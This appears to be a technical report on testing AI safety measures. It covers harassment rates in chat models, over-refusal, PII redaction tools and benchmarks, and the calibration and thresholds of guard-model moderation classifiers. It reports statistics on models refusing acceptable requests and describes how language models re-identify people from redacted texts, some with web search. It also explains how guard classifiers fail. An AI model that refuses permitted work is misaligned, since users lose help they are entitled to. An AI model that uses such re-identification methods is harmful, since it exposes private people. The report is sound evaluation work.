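Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of a change by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which cancels some of the error the two simulations share. The predicted direction was right for all three changes in hate and for the first two in harassment. For the latest change in harassment, the simulated rate fell slightly, from 37.6 to 36.5, while the actual rate rose. This miss matters little because the rise was small enough to be chance.

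The challenge set did at least as well as the simulation for harassment and hate. It correctly predicted the direction of change for both categories in all three releases, although the result for hate in the last release depends on using the older card's figure for GPT-5.2. It also led to a better estimate of GPT-5.4's harassment rate (47.6, against the simulation's 36.5), but assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been closer still. For hate, the simulation's estimate of 25.1 was the best of the three, though well below the actual rate of 39.0. The simulation's advantage across all nine categories of disallowed content therefore does not extend to harassment.

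Over the whole period, however, the challenge set showed the wrong trend. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, failures on the harassment prompts fell from 24.1 to 21.0 percent, while harassment in ChatGPT roughly doubled. Failures on the hate prompts fell by half, while hate in ChatGPT more than tripled. These increases are too large to be due to chance. From one model to the next, the challenge set results moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and these errors accumulated until the overall change had the wrong direction.

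One possible reason is that developers work on the kinds of prompts that caused earlier failures, while new failures appear elsewhere. Another is that users changed what they asked for, which would raise the actual rate without any change in the models. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a better challenge score suggests that a model handles known hard cases better, but it isn't evidence that fewer users will see abuse.

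Simulated tests can show a problem that doesn't appear in real use. In August, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users.

Changes in method also make it hard to compare estimated rates of harassment in real use. In April, OpenAI estimated that about 56 in 100,000 turns with GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy. In July, it forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had substantially changed its simulation pipeline in between. When it simulated both models with the new pipeline, the only significant differences between them were in sexual content and mental health, so most of the drop in harassment must come from the change in method. OpenAI also says that the changes made it infeasible to check the April forecast fairly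 against GPT-5.5's real traffic.

The 8.6 figure is still useful for comparison with others from the same pipeline, but it is a poor basis for planning a review team or announcing that harassment has fallen since GPT-5.4. OpenAI's forecasts also leave out the filters around the model, which should lower the rate users experience.

### Refusing acceptable requests

A model can get a perfect score on all these tests by refusing every request. Refusing a request that the policy allows is the opposite error, called over-refusal. It is especially likely when a request mentions abuse, such as when a teenager pastes in a bully's messages and asks how to reply, or a forum moderator asks for help sorting hateful posts.

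Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) published an early test, *XSTest*, with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Like other handwritten prompts, these can't show how often a model refuses requests in real use.

OpenAI now plots the rate at which a model handles harmful requests safely against its helpfulness on legitimate ones, so a model that becomes safer only by refusing more scores lower on helpfulness. GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures compared with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, which is good evidence that its safety scores do not come from refusals. According to OpenAI, it is also less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats. But OpenAI measures helpfulness especially on topics that are sensitive or easy to misinterpret, so the chart does not give a rate for ordinary traffic. None of the 20 categories in the study by Williams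 and colleagues covers over-refusal.

A developer could measure over-refusal on the same replayed conversations. One grader labels the replies for harassment, and a second finds refusals and decides whether the policy allowed the request. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 turns contain an acceptable request that mentions abuse, and the model refuses 40 of them. Over-refusal is then 2 percent of those requests, or 40 per 100,000 turns. The second figure can be compared directly with the harassment rate because both are per 100,000 turns. If a new model cuts harassing replies from 60 to 30 per 100,000 turns but raises these refusals from 40 to 400, it prevents 30 harassing replies and refuses 360 more acceptable requests.

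Searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss many of these cases. A model may translate a threatening letter but soften the threat, which could be worse for the recipient than an outright refusal. The grader therefore has to compare the reply with the request. Old traffic may also contain too few of these requests, because people stop asking a model that has refused them before.

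### Other developers

Anthropic's system cards for its Claude models have covered the same two kinds of error by reporting the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmlessly and the share of benign requests that it refuses. Anthropic prepared those prompts for the test, so the results are the same kind of measurement as OpenAI's challenge-set scores, but the two can't be compared directly because the prompts and policies differ. There may be no published rate of harassment per 100,000 real turns for any other company's chat assistant.

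Outsiders could compare companies by giving each model the same WildChat prompts and using one harassment policy for all of them. The 10,000 prompts that Sheahan and Carroll used for their general comparison would be too few, because at GPT-5.4's rate in ChatGPT they would produce about six harassing replies per model.

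## Checking that redaction works

Companies use redaction tools on a model's replies, on stored logs and on the real conversations they build tests from. A tool can fail by leaving a personal detail in place or by removing harmless text. It can also remove every name and number but leave enough for a reader to work out who the text is about.

### How a redactor finds personal details

The simplest method is to search for a pattern, such as three digits, a hyphen and four more digits. Patterns work well for email addresses and card numbers in their standard form, but they miss phone numbers spelled out in words and most names.

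A named-entity model learns from labelled text to find names of people, places and organisations by their context. It can label "Will" as a name in "Will called the police" and leave it unlabelled in "Will you call the police?" Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines pattern matching with a model of this kind.

An operator can also prompt a general language model to remove personal details. The model can follow a rule such as "remove the customers' names but keep the staff's", but it costs more to run and may change other words as it rewrites the text. The police-report tool that Walia and colleagues built on GPT-4.1 therefore compares each output with the original and tries again if too much has changed outside the redactions.

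In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a token classifier, as a free download. OpenAI trained a small language model, then replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that labels every token. The classifier labels a whole text in one pass, using the words on both sides of each token, and is small enough to run on a laptop.

The redaction tool looks for eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each kind has four labels, for a token that begins a detail, continues it, ends it or is the whole detail. One more label marks ordinary text, for a total of 33. In "Call Ben Morgan today", "Ben" should be labeled as the beginning of a name and "Morgan" as the end.

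Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token separately can produce an impossible sequence. Suppose, with invented scores, that "Ben" scores 1.4 as the beginning of a name and 1.0 as a complete name, while "Morgan" scores 2.0 as ordinary text and 1.5 as the end of a name. The highest-scoring labels would mark a name that begins but never ends. Privacy Filter instead uses Viterbi decoding, which finds the permitted sequence of labels with the highest total score. Labeling "Ben" as a complete name and "Morgan" as ordinary text scores 3.0, while labeling "Ben Morgan" as one name scores 2.9, so the tool would mask the first name and leave the surname visible.

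Six bias settings change these totals by making it easier or harder to stay in ordinary text, or to start, continue or end a detail. If the operator adds 0.2 to the step from the beginning of a name to its end, "Ben Morgan" scores 3.1 and the tool masks both words. This setting raises recall but lowers precision, because the tool will also mask more harmless words elsewhere. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

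OpenAI trained the tool to find details of private people. Adjusting the biases does not change what the tool treats as personal, so an operator who wants a different rule has to fine-tune it.

### Tokens, characters, spans and documents

Suppose a text contains the name "Anna Kowalska-Reyes" and a tool masks only "Anna Kowalska". The result depends on the unit of scoring:

| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
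| Token | Partial credit, depending on how the name divides into tokens |
| Character | 13 of 19 characters masked, or 68 percent |
| Span (the whole detail, with exact boundaries) | A miss |
| Document | A failure, because part of a name is still there |

Span scores can be too harsh, since a tool that masks one comma too many also gets no credit. Token scores can be too kind, since half a surname may be enough to find somebody. The gap can be large. On CredData, a collection of computer code that contains passwords and keys, Privacy Filter has an F1 of 0.84 by token and 0.62 by span. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

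F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It gives both errors equal weight, although a missed password usually does more harm than a masked comma.

The document score is the most useful for deciding whether to release or store a text, because one missed detail can identify a person. It is also much harder to do well on. If a document contains 50 identifiers and a tool catches each with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others, it has about a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) of catching them all. To catch every identifier in 99 percent of such documents, the tool would need a recall of 99.98 percent.

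A tool that misses a detail once tends to miss similar ones, so real misses are not independent. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) gives examples, modelled on real failures, in which Presidio finds the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia". A student who never types capitals could therefore go unmasked for a whole session. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, so it may also repeatedly miss names from the same groups of people.

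Suppose a tool misses 500 of the 50,000 identifiers in 1,000 documents, which is a recall of 99 percent. If the misses are independent, about 395 documents contain at least one. If each affected document contains ten misses, only 50 documents are affected, but the people in them are badly exposed. Testers therefore have to count the documents that contain misses instead of calculating that number from recall. They should also report results separately for different languages and kinds of name.

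A few misses can also be more serious when a name is repeated. If a name appears 20 times in a document and the tool masks it 19 times, the remaining mention reveals whom the 19 labels refer to.

### From synthetic text to real documents

Privacy Filter's best-known score is a token-level F1 of 0.96 on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of synthetic texts in six languages. Its precision is 94 percent and its recall is 98 percent.

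OpenAI found that many of the apparent errors were mistakes in the dataset's labels, and correcting them raised the F1 to 0.97. A language model reviewed details that Privacy Filter had flagged but that were unlabelled in the dataset, and people checked 100 of its decisions. This procedure can show that an apparent false alarm was correct, but it cannot find a name that was neither flagged nor labelled. The corrected score is therefore better evidence about precision than about recall.

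In OpenAI's other tests on synthetic text, the tool depended heavily on context. It caught 92 percent of phone numbers that followed a clue such as "my home number is", 57 percent when the clue came afterwards, and 32 percent when there was no clue. It may therefore often miss a phone number that a customer sends on its own in reply to a question. It caught only 41 percent of addresses, even when a clue came first, and 67 percent of details whose digits were written as words.

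A redaction tool can score poorly partly because its definition of personal data differs from the test set's. Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.55 on SPY, a synthetic set of legal and medical questions, partly because SPY counts only the questioner's own details as personal and Privacy Filter also masked other people's. After fine-tuning on a tenth of SPY's training data, its F1 was 0.96.

Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, tested 35 tools on 200 documents such as emails, medical records and government forms. They based most of the documents on real ones and filled in invented details. The median document has 108 labelled details, compared with three per text in a dataset from the publisher of PII-Masking-300k.

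They divide details into those that a tool must always remove, such as a password, and those that depend on the context, such as the figures in a financial report. Their R-Score counts how much of the mandatory details the tool covers:

R-Score = mandatory details covered / (number of mandatory details + penalties)

The R-Score penalizes a tool for removing harmless text or masking only part of a contextual detail, but not for leaving one entirely unmasked. If a document has ten mandatory details and a tool masks eight of them plus two harmless words, the tool's R-Score is 8/(10 + 2), or 0.67, while its F1 is 0.80.

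Privacy Filter's R-Score is 0.58. In simple cases like this example, that corresponds to an F1 of about 0.73, so switching from F1 to R-Score explains only part of the drop from 0.96. Large general-purpose models, which edited the documents with their own file tools, had an average R-Score of 0.71.

People disagree about what to remove, so no tool can match everyone's choices. When 85 people redacted parts of these documents, they removed 89 percent of the mandatory details and left 94 percent of the harmless passages alone. They removed 48 percent of the contextual details, but some people removed nearly all of them and others hardly any. On the 48 documents in this study, the participants' majority choice had an R-Score of 0.77, slightly below the large models' 0.81.

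The hardest test used real police reports. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a report without names, mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. Walia and colleagues built bc2 to remove these details, and prosecutors used it in more than 119,000 cases in 2025.

To test it, they obtained 4,879 reports from 42 states through public records requests. They used the 1,067 that had at least 250 words of narrative and no details already blacked out. GPT-5.5 searched the redacted narratives for anything left behind, and the researchers corrected its labels with a sample of human ones. A single missed name counted as a failure:

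| Tool | Narratives with at least one name left |
|---|---|
| No redaction | 97.8% |
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL (another OpenAI tool), with GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2 | 2.1% |

Counting all three kinds of information that the law covers, bc2 failed on 3.3 percent of narratives. The comparison favours bc2, because its makers ran the test and had used errors found in the same reports to improve its prompts. They acknowledge that this may have made its failure rate too low. The other tools had no such tuning, and Privacy Filter may have left some names in by design, since it is meant to find only private people. Accounting for these differences could narrow the gap between 2 and 67 percent, but is unlikely to close it.

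A redaction tool can score well per detail but poorly per document when documents are long. For example, a tool that catches 98 percent of name mentions would leave at least one name in about two thirds of narratives with 54 mentions each, if its misses were independent. This makes Privacy Filter's results on police reports and synthetic text less contradictory than they look.

Prosecutors' offices that used bc2 reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7 percent of cases. The rate is probably low in part because people who read a report to decide on a charge do not notice or report every remaining name. Complaints are therefore a poor substitute for a deliberate search for missed names.

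### When a tool removes too much

A tool can achieve perfect recall by blacking out the whole page, so a test also has to measure what the tool removes by mistake. Zhou and colleagues examined 1,000 online mathematics lessons that a tutoring company had redacted with Presidio and some rules of its own. The tool had mislabelled parts of calculations as phone, course and driving licence numbers.

In 65 percent of the 4,648 messages that contained redactions, the tool had removed at least one item that was not personal data. Nearly all of the items it had labelled as driving licence numbers were something else. It had also missed 159 names, so the lessons were still not anonymous.

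The researchers did not have the original text, so they used a language model to judge from the surrounding messages whether each label had replaced a personal detail. Three researchers refined the model's prompt by checking its answers. The 65 percent is still an estimate, but labels such as "licence number" in the middle of a division calculation make it plausible.

They then replaced the real personal details with invented ones and filled in the mistaken redactions to create a test set called MathEd-PII. On it, Presidio had a recall of 75 percent and a precision of 25 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, when told which passages were mathematical, had a recall of 76 percent and a precision of 89 percent. The test may favour language models because one helped create the labels, but Presidio's 3,386 false alarms for dates alone leave little doubt that it was less precise.

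The travel agency could have the same problem with booking references, flight numbers and prices. Its tester should therefore count how many of these the redaction leaves in place, as well as how many phone numbers it removes.

### What an attacker can still work out

A direct identifier, such as a full name or an email address, identifies a person on its own, while an indirect identifier, such as an age, a job or a town, does so only in combination with others. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation from 2000 that postcode, date of birth and sex together uniquely identify 87 percent of Americans. A tool can therefore redact every direct identifier and still leave a person identifiable.

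To measure this risk, Krčo and colleagues created 100 profiles from US census data and added invented names, phone numbers and other direct identifiers. GPT-4.1 turned each profile into a text, such as a conversation with a doctor. After a redaction tool processed the text, GPT-4.1 acted as the attacker and tried to recover the details. The attack succeeded if it recovered a direct identifier, or if the indirect identifiers it recovered gave it better than a one in five chance of picking out the right person in the US population.

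The texts stated the details in a standard form, stated them in an unusual form, or only hinted at them. The hints covered indirect identifiers only:

| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Hints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure (Microsoft's paid service) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |

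Azure had the lowest rates for stated details but also removed a lot of harmless text. With 100 profiles, differences of a few points could be due to chance. When details were in standard form, most of the successful attacks relied on indirect identifiers, because the tools had usually removed the direct ones. In a smaller test, Presidio's failure rate was 48 percent in English, 88 percent in Spanish and 86 percent in Chinese.

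These rates do not apply to average customers, because Krčo and colleagues chose profiles whose indirect identifiers alone would pick out the right person more than 90 percent of the time. But they used an old model as the attacker because GPT-5 often refused to guess, and a newer model without such refusals might recover more.

In another method, one language model attacks the text and a second rewrites it until the attack fails. In tests, the attacker succeeded on 2 percent of the texts with standard details when the method had the full list of details to protect, and on 44 percent when it had only five of the 15 kinds of detail. A tester who checks a tool only against the tool's own list of categories will therefore underestimate the risk.

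An attacker with web search can go further and name the person. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) had a language model write 822 invented interviews about the working lives of real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. They removed the names and asked various models to identify the speakers. The five best configurations were right 47 to 48 percent of the time. Search helped, but three open models identified 15 to 28 percent of the speakers without it.

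Wen and Li then used Presidio to mask the remaining named entities in 143 of the interviews. The average success rate of 12 attackers fell from 75 to 62 percent, but at least one attacker still identified the speaker in 85 percent of interviews. Presidio changed only 0.4 percent of the characters, because the revealing parts were mostly ordinary descriptions of a job or project. When a model trained on earlier attacks chose which passages to remove, the average success rate was 35 percent.

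At least one model had already identified the speaker in each of these 143 interviews, and all the speakers had spoken publicly about themselves. The 85 percent figure therefore shows how little masking helps people who are already easy to find, not the risk for an average person.

In July 2026, the European Commission set out how Google must anonymise its search data before sharing it with competing search engines. Google may include a search only if each name or unusual word in it has appeared in searches by at least 50 signed-in users. Google must also remove very long searches, and at least 1,000 users must share each combination of language, location and device type.

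In *Anonymous in Name Only*, Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) examined six months of searches from Ireland and Spain that had gone through this process. Using public websites and a language model that picked out promising records, they identified about a dozen people from 100 Spanish records and five from a narrower set of 15. They had chosen both sets because the people in them looked easy to identify, so the figures show that identification is possible but can't be used to estimate how many users are at risk.

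The researchers found that the rules check each part of a record separately, so the rules can miss a search that contains only common words but is unique when combined with its place and date. In the Irish data, about 44 percent of records were unique when the researchers combined the search with its location, language, device and day. A unique record does not necessarily identify anyone, but an attacker could try to match it with other data. Many direct identifiers had also survived because the detector missed their unusual formats.

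Google's parent company, Alphabet, supplied the data. The Commission had earlier rejected Alphabet's proposal for stricter anonymisation, so Alphabet had an interest in the outcome. That is a reason to have someone independent repeat the exercise. The Commission also relies on contracts that forbid recipients to identify anybody, and this exercise could not test how well those contracts would work.

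### A guarantee about one attacker

A re-identification test measures only how well one attacker did on one set of documents. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to turn an attacker's guesses into a list of candidate identities with a known error rate.

The auditor starts with documents whose subjects are known and a pool of candidates that includes those subjects. For each document, the attacker gives every candidate a probability. The auditor then adds the true subject's probability to those of all the candidates the attacker considers more likely. A low total means the attacker was close. With 100 documents and a target of 95 percent, the 96th lowest total becomes the cutoff.

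For a new document, the auditor calculates the same total for each candidate and lists everyone at or below the cutoff. If the attacker gives four candidates probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, their totals are 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00. With a cutoff of 0.85, the list contains the first two, so the attacker has narrowed the four candidates to two.

The method guarantees that at least 95 percent of such lists will contain the true person, on average over many documents, but the guarantee does not apply to any particular document or group of people. A longer list indicates better redaction. In a test on 1,268 court cases, an attacker who knew only basic facts about each case was typically left with the whole pool, while one who also had keywords from the cases could narrow it to a single case. Removing indirect identifiers from the released text as well increased the second attacker's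 typical list to four cases.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The new documents must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning they come from the same mix and could have been drawn in any order. The attacker must use the same model, tools and background information. The true person must be in the pool.

Huang and colleagues deliberately violated these conditions. When they calibrated the method on one form of redaction and tested it on another, the lists contained the true person 92.3 percent of the time. When they cut the attacker's background information from ten posts per blogger to one, the figure was 83.5 percent. A short list is therefore a good reason to hold a document back, but a long list does not show that the document is safe, because a better attacker may appear after its release.

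### Test sets made from real chats

Testers who replay real conversations usually remove identifiers first, as WildChat's publishers did before releasing theirs. The results above suggest that such conversations can still identify people. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymised form, and found 43 matches (3.4 percent) to people or their published work that held up under several rounds of checking. Without the true identities, they could not be certain of the matches or count the people they had missed.

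Some speakers are easy to find because the interviews were about their work. A request for a recipe reveals less than such an interview, but a long conversation about an illness or a dispute with a manager may reveal more and do greater harm. A company should therefore treat a redacted test set as personal data. EU law also treats it as personal data if only the direct identifiers have been removed, because such data counts as pseudonymous rather than anonymous.

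The test set needs the same protection as the original logs. Graders don't need web search to label a reply, so the tester can switch it off for them. Before publishing examples, the company should either have an attacker with web search try to identify the people in them or replace them with new examples that show the same failure.

Redacting too much can spoil the test. If a tool removes every place, time and relationship from a conversation, a grader may no longer be able to tell a threat from a routine message to a plumber. For an internal test, restricting who can read the conversations is often better than removing more of their content.

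### An end-to-end test with invented records

Even a good redaction tool misses text that never passes through it, as can happen with tool calls and logs in AWS's system. The tester therefore needs to check the whole system, and can use invented records to avoid exposing anyone's data.

Suppose the travel agency invents 300 customers, each with a name, address, phone number, email address, age, job and home town. The tester puts these details everywhere real ones enter the system, such as emails, attachments and the booking database. Some are in standard form, while others are in lower case, split across lines or written in another language. The tester also adds 500 details that should not be redacted, such as flight numbers, prices, an embassy's address and the agency's own phone number.

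The invented details have to look real. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to ignore placeholders and sample passwords, so it could leave an obviously fake entry in place even if it would redact a real one. The agency can use phone numbers and email addresses that it owns, so that neither a leak nor a test message affects a stranger.

Before the test, the tester writes down where each invented detail is allowed to appear. For example, a customer's name may appear in the reply to that customer but not in the analytics log. The system then handles the test requests as it would real ones, with all its filters and tools switched on. Afterwards, the tester searches the replies, logs, tool calls and stored summaries for the invented details, ignoring differences in capitals, spaces and punctuation.

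If direct identifiers of 12 of the 300 customers turn up where they should not, the failure rate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 2.1 to 6.9 percent. Even if none turned up, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent. The tester can then give an attacker model the remaining text and the customer list, and count how many more customers it can match by age, job and town. Matching is easier with a list of 300 than among all the agency's customers, so this count can serve as a warning but does not estimate the real risk.

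If 40 of the 500 harmless details are missing, the system has wrongly removed 8 percent of them. The result should report both leaks and wrong removals, because a change of settings that reduces the number of customers whose data leaks from 12 to three may also raise the number of harmless details removed from 40 to 200.

These failure rates apply to planted details, not real traffic, and cover only the formats the tester thought of. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of real redacted conversations, under strict access rules, and add any new kind of miss to the invented records. The test also cannot detect memorised data. But the agency can rerun it whenever a supplier updates a filter, and a new leak will show up in the search, along with where it occurred.

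## Checking that moderation classifiers work

The travel agency also has to test how well its harassment filter's scores separate violations from acceptable text, and whether they still do so on the agency's own conversations.

### Where the score comes from

Many moderation classifiers are guard models, which are language models that developers have trained to label a prompt or response as "safe" or "unsafe". Before a guard writes its first word, it computes a raw number, called a logit, for each word it could write. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, turn the logits z of the two verdict words into a score between 0 and 1:

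score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

If "unsafe" has a logit of 2.0 and "safe" has 1.0, the score is 0.73. The score measures how strongly the guard favours one verdict over the other. Like Perspective's score, it does not measure how severe the abuse is.

Customers of a paid guard service that returns only labels have nothing to tune, but anyone who runs an open model can read the logits behind its verdict and use them to set a threshold. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for Qwen3Guard, a family of open guards, although Wang and Li argue that Qwen3Guard gives operators nothing to tune because it writes its verdict as text.

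Asking a guard to state its confidence in words is a poor substitute. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with thresholds that allowed at most 1 percent false positives. On several datasets, using the stated confidence caught none of the cases the guard should have flagged.

### Recall at low false positive rates

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random acceptable text. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

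A classifier can have a high AUROC and still be useless as a filter. Suppose 5 percent of acceptable texts score higher than every violation, and every violation scores higher than the other 95 percent. The AUROC is 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1 percent the classifier catches no violations. Most of the area under the curve comes from thresholds that few operators would accept, because those thresholds would block a large share of acceptable texts.

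F1, which combines precision and recall, usually describes a single threshold, and it changes with the share of violations in the test set. A classifier with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate has an F1 of 0.92 if half the test set violates the policy. At 60 violations per 100,000, close to GPT-5.4's harassment rate in ChatGPT, the same classifier has an F1 of 0.02, because it raises about 5,000 false flags and 54 correct ones.

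Two guards with nearly the same F1 can also catch very different shares of harmful requests at a low false positive rate. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) compares Iris, a guard from the AI company Reflection, with seven open models. On user requests, Iris had an F1 of 0.888 and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had 0.885. When each could flag at most 5 percent of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6 percent of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6 percent. Iris's lead may be smaller on other benchmarks and policies, because Reflection built this benchmark and trained Iris on its own policy, while DeepSeek was given it in a prompt.

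DeepSeek did badly at the stricter setting because its scores cluster near 0 and 1. This is common in models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found an extreme case in a reasoning guard for text and images, with 99.8 percent of its scores at 0 or 1. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

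Suppose, for example, that 80 percent of violations and 3 percent of acceptable texts all score exactly 1. Even the highest possible threshold flags all of these texts, so the operator cannot get the false positive rate below 3 percent without switching the filter off.

Na tested only one reasoning guard, but Chegini and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared several models with and without reasoning. Reasoning generally raised overall accuracy, but in a safety classifier based on Llama-3-8B it cut recall at a 1 percent false positive rate from 40.0 to 13.8 percent. For one harmless prompt, the model's probability of "unsafe" rose from 9 to 99 percent as it reasoned. When mistakes score as high as correct verdicts, no threshold can separate them. Combining the scores with and without reasoning kept much of the benefit of each.

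### Calibration and temperature scaling

An operator may want to read a score of 0.7 as a 70 percent chance of a violation. That works only if the classifier is calibrated. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which the tester sorts texts into groups with similar scores and compares each group's average score with its actual violation rate:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of texts in the group × |violation rate − average score|)

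Here is a small example with 1,000 invented texts:

| Average score | Texts | Violations | Violation rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

Many papers, including Na's, instead group texts by the guard's confidence in its verdict. Texts with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 then fall into the same group, because the guard's confidence is 90 percent in both cases. That confidence is too low for the first and too high for the second, so the errors partly cancel and the ECE drops to 4 percent. Testers should check how each paper defines ECE before comparing figures.

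A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a guard useful. If 60 in 100,000 replies are violations, a guard that scores every reply 0.0006 has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't separate violations from harmless replies.

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to improve calibration. The tester divides the logits by one number, the temperature, chosen so that the scores fit a labelled sample. A temperature of 2 has this effect:

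| Score before | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Scaling changes the scores but not their order, so the ROC curve and the recall at any given false positive rate stay the same. A threshold of 0.75 after scaling flags exactly the texts that a threshold of 0.90 flagged before. An operator who keeps the threshold at 0.90 after a supplier rescales the scores this way will unintentionally flag fewer texts. Scaling also can't help a guard whose scores are all 0 or 1, because tied scores remain tied.

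For Na's own guard, which does not reason, a single temperature cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3 to 1.5 percent. A temperature can also help on datasets other than the one used to choose it. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) chose each guard's temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others. This helped most when the guards classified responses. For prompts, correcting a guard's built-in preference for one label usually worked better.

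Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared the calibration of 13 guards on seven datasets. The last column of this selection shows how many harmless prompts each guard flagged in a set of prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito:

| Guard | Average ECE | Range across datasets | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 2–16% | 12.1% |
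| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2–27% | 5.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2–24% | 23.0% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.8% | 2–29% | 26.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 3–21% | 10.2% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 3–30% | 19.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3–27% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3–27% | 19.8% |

LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model, compares how well each label explains the words of the text instead of predicting a verdict word. It has the best average ECE, but each guard's ECE varies far more across datasets than the average varies across guards. An operator therefore can't infer from this table how well any of them would be calibrated on customer emails.

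### A threshold meets new traffic

Developers often set thresholds on tidy collections of harmless prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested what happens to such thresholds on real chats. They studied detectors that look for jailbreaks, mostly in a model's internal activity. They set each threshold to flag 5 percent of harmless prompts, using 200 from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. Then they ran the detectors on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, the collection from a public chatbot demo. The table gives the false positive rates for one detector, MTK, on four models:

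| Model | Threshold set on curated prompts | Threshold set on real chats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% |

The curated prompts scored lower than the real ones, so the thresholds set on them were too low. With only 200 prompts, the researchers expected chance alone to push the rate up to about 9 percent, but it reached 27 percent. On WildChat, thresholds from curated prompts pushed the rate above the 5 percent target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly. These detectors do not look for harassment, but a harassment filter could fail in the same way if real users write differently from the people who wrote its test prompts.

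The sample of harmless texts also has to be large enough to set the threshold precisely. A threshold for a 1 percent false positive rate depends on the highest-scoring 1 percent of those texts. That is only two texts in a sample of 200, but 100 in a sample of 10,000, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth of its value. For a rate of 0.1 percent, the tester needs 100,000 harmless texts to get the same precision.

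One threshold may not suit every source of text. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own security filter, describes a check in which the tester chooses a new threshold for each source at the same target rate and looks at how much the thresholds vary. If the travel agency needs 0.6 for chat messages and 0.9 for forwarded complaints, a single threshold will block too many complaints or miss too much abuse in chat.

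Some operators have promised not to read their customers' conversations, so they can't label a sample of them. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) used labelled data from elsewhere to train models that predict whether a moderation classifier's verdict is right. They used 13 safety and security datasets and always tested on one that the model had not been trained on. Even the best model had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206, meaning that its predicted probabilities typically differed from the actual rates by about 20 percentage points.

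The predictions were better at ranking verdicts by reliability, with an AUROC of up to 0.78. By accepting only the verdicts that looked most reliable, Faulkner and colleagues could keep between 37.5 and 52.0 percent of all verdicts, depending on the guard, and 15 percent of those they kept were wrong. An operator could use such predictions to decide which verdicts to review, but they are too poorly calibrated to estimate how often a filter is wrong.

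### When the policy changes

The definition of a violation can change even if the traffic does not. Ding and colleagues sorted 4,000 English prompts and responses into five levels of severity, then applied three policies to them. The strict policy accepts only harmless texts, while the loose one also accepts those of low and moderate severity. The researchers chose a new threshold for each policy. These are the F1 scores on prompts:

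| Guard | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.830 | 0.752 | 0.671 |
| FlexGuard | 0.840 | 0.831 | 0.783 |

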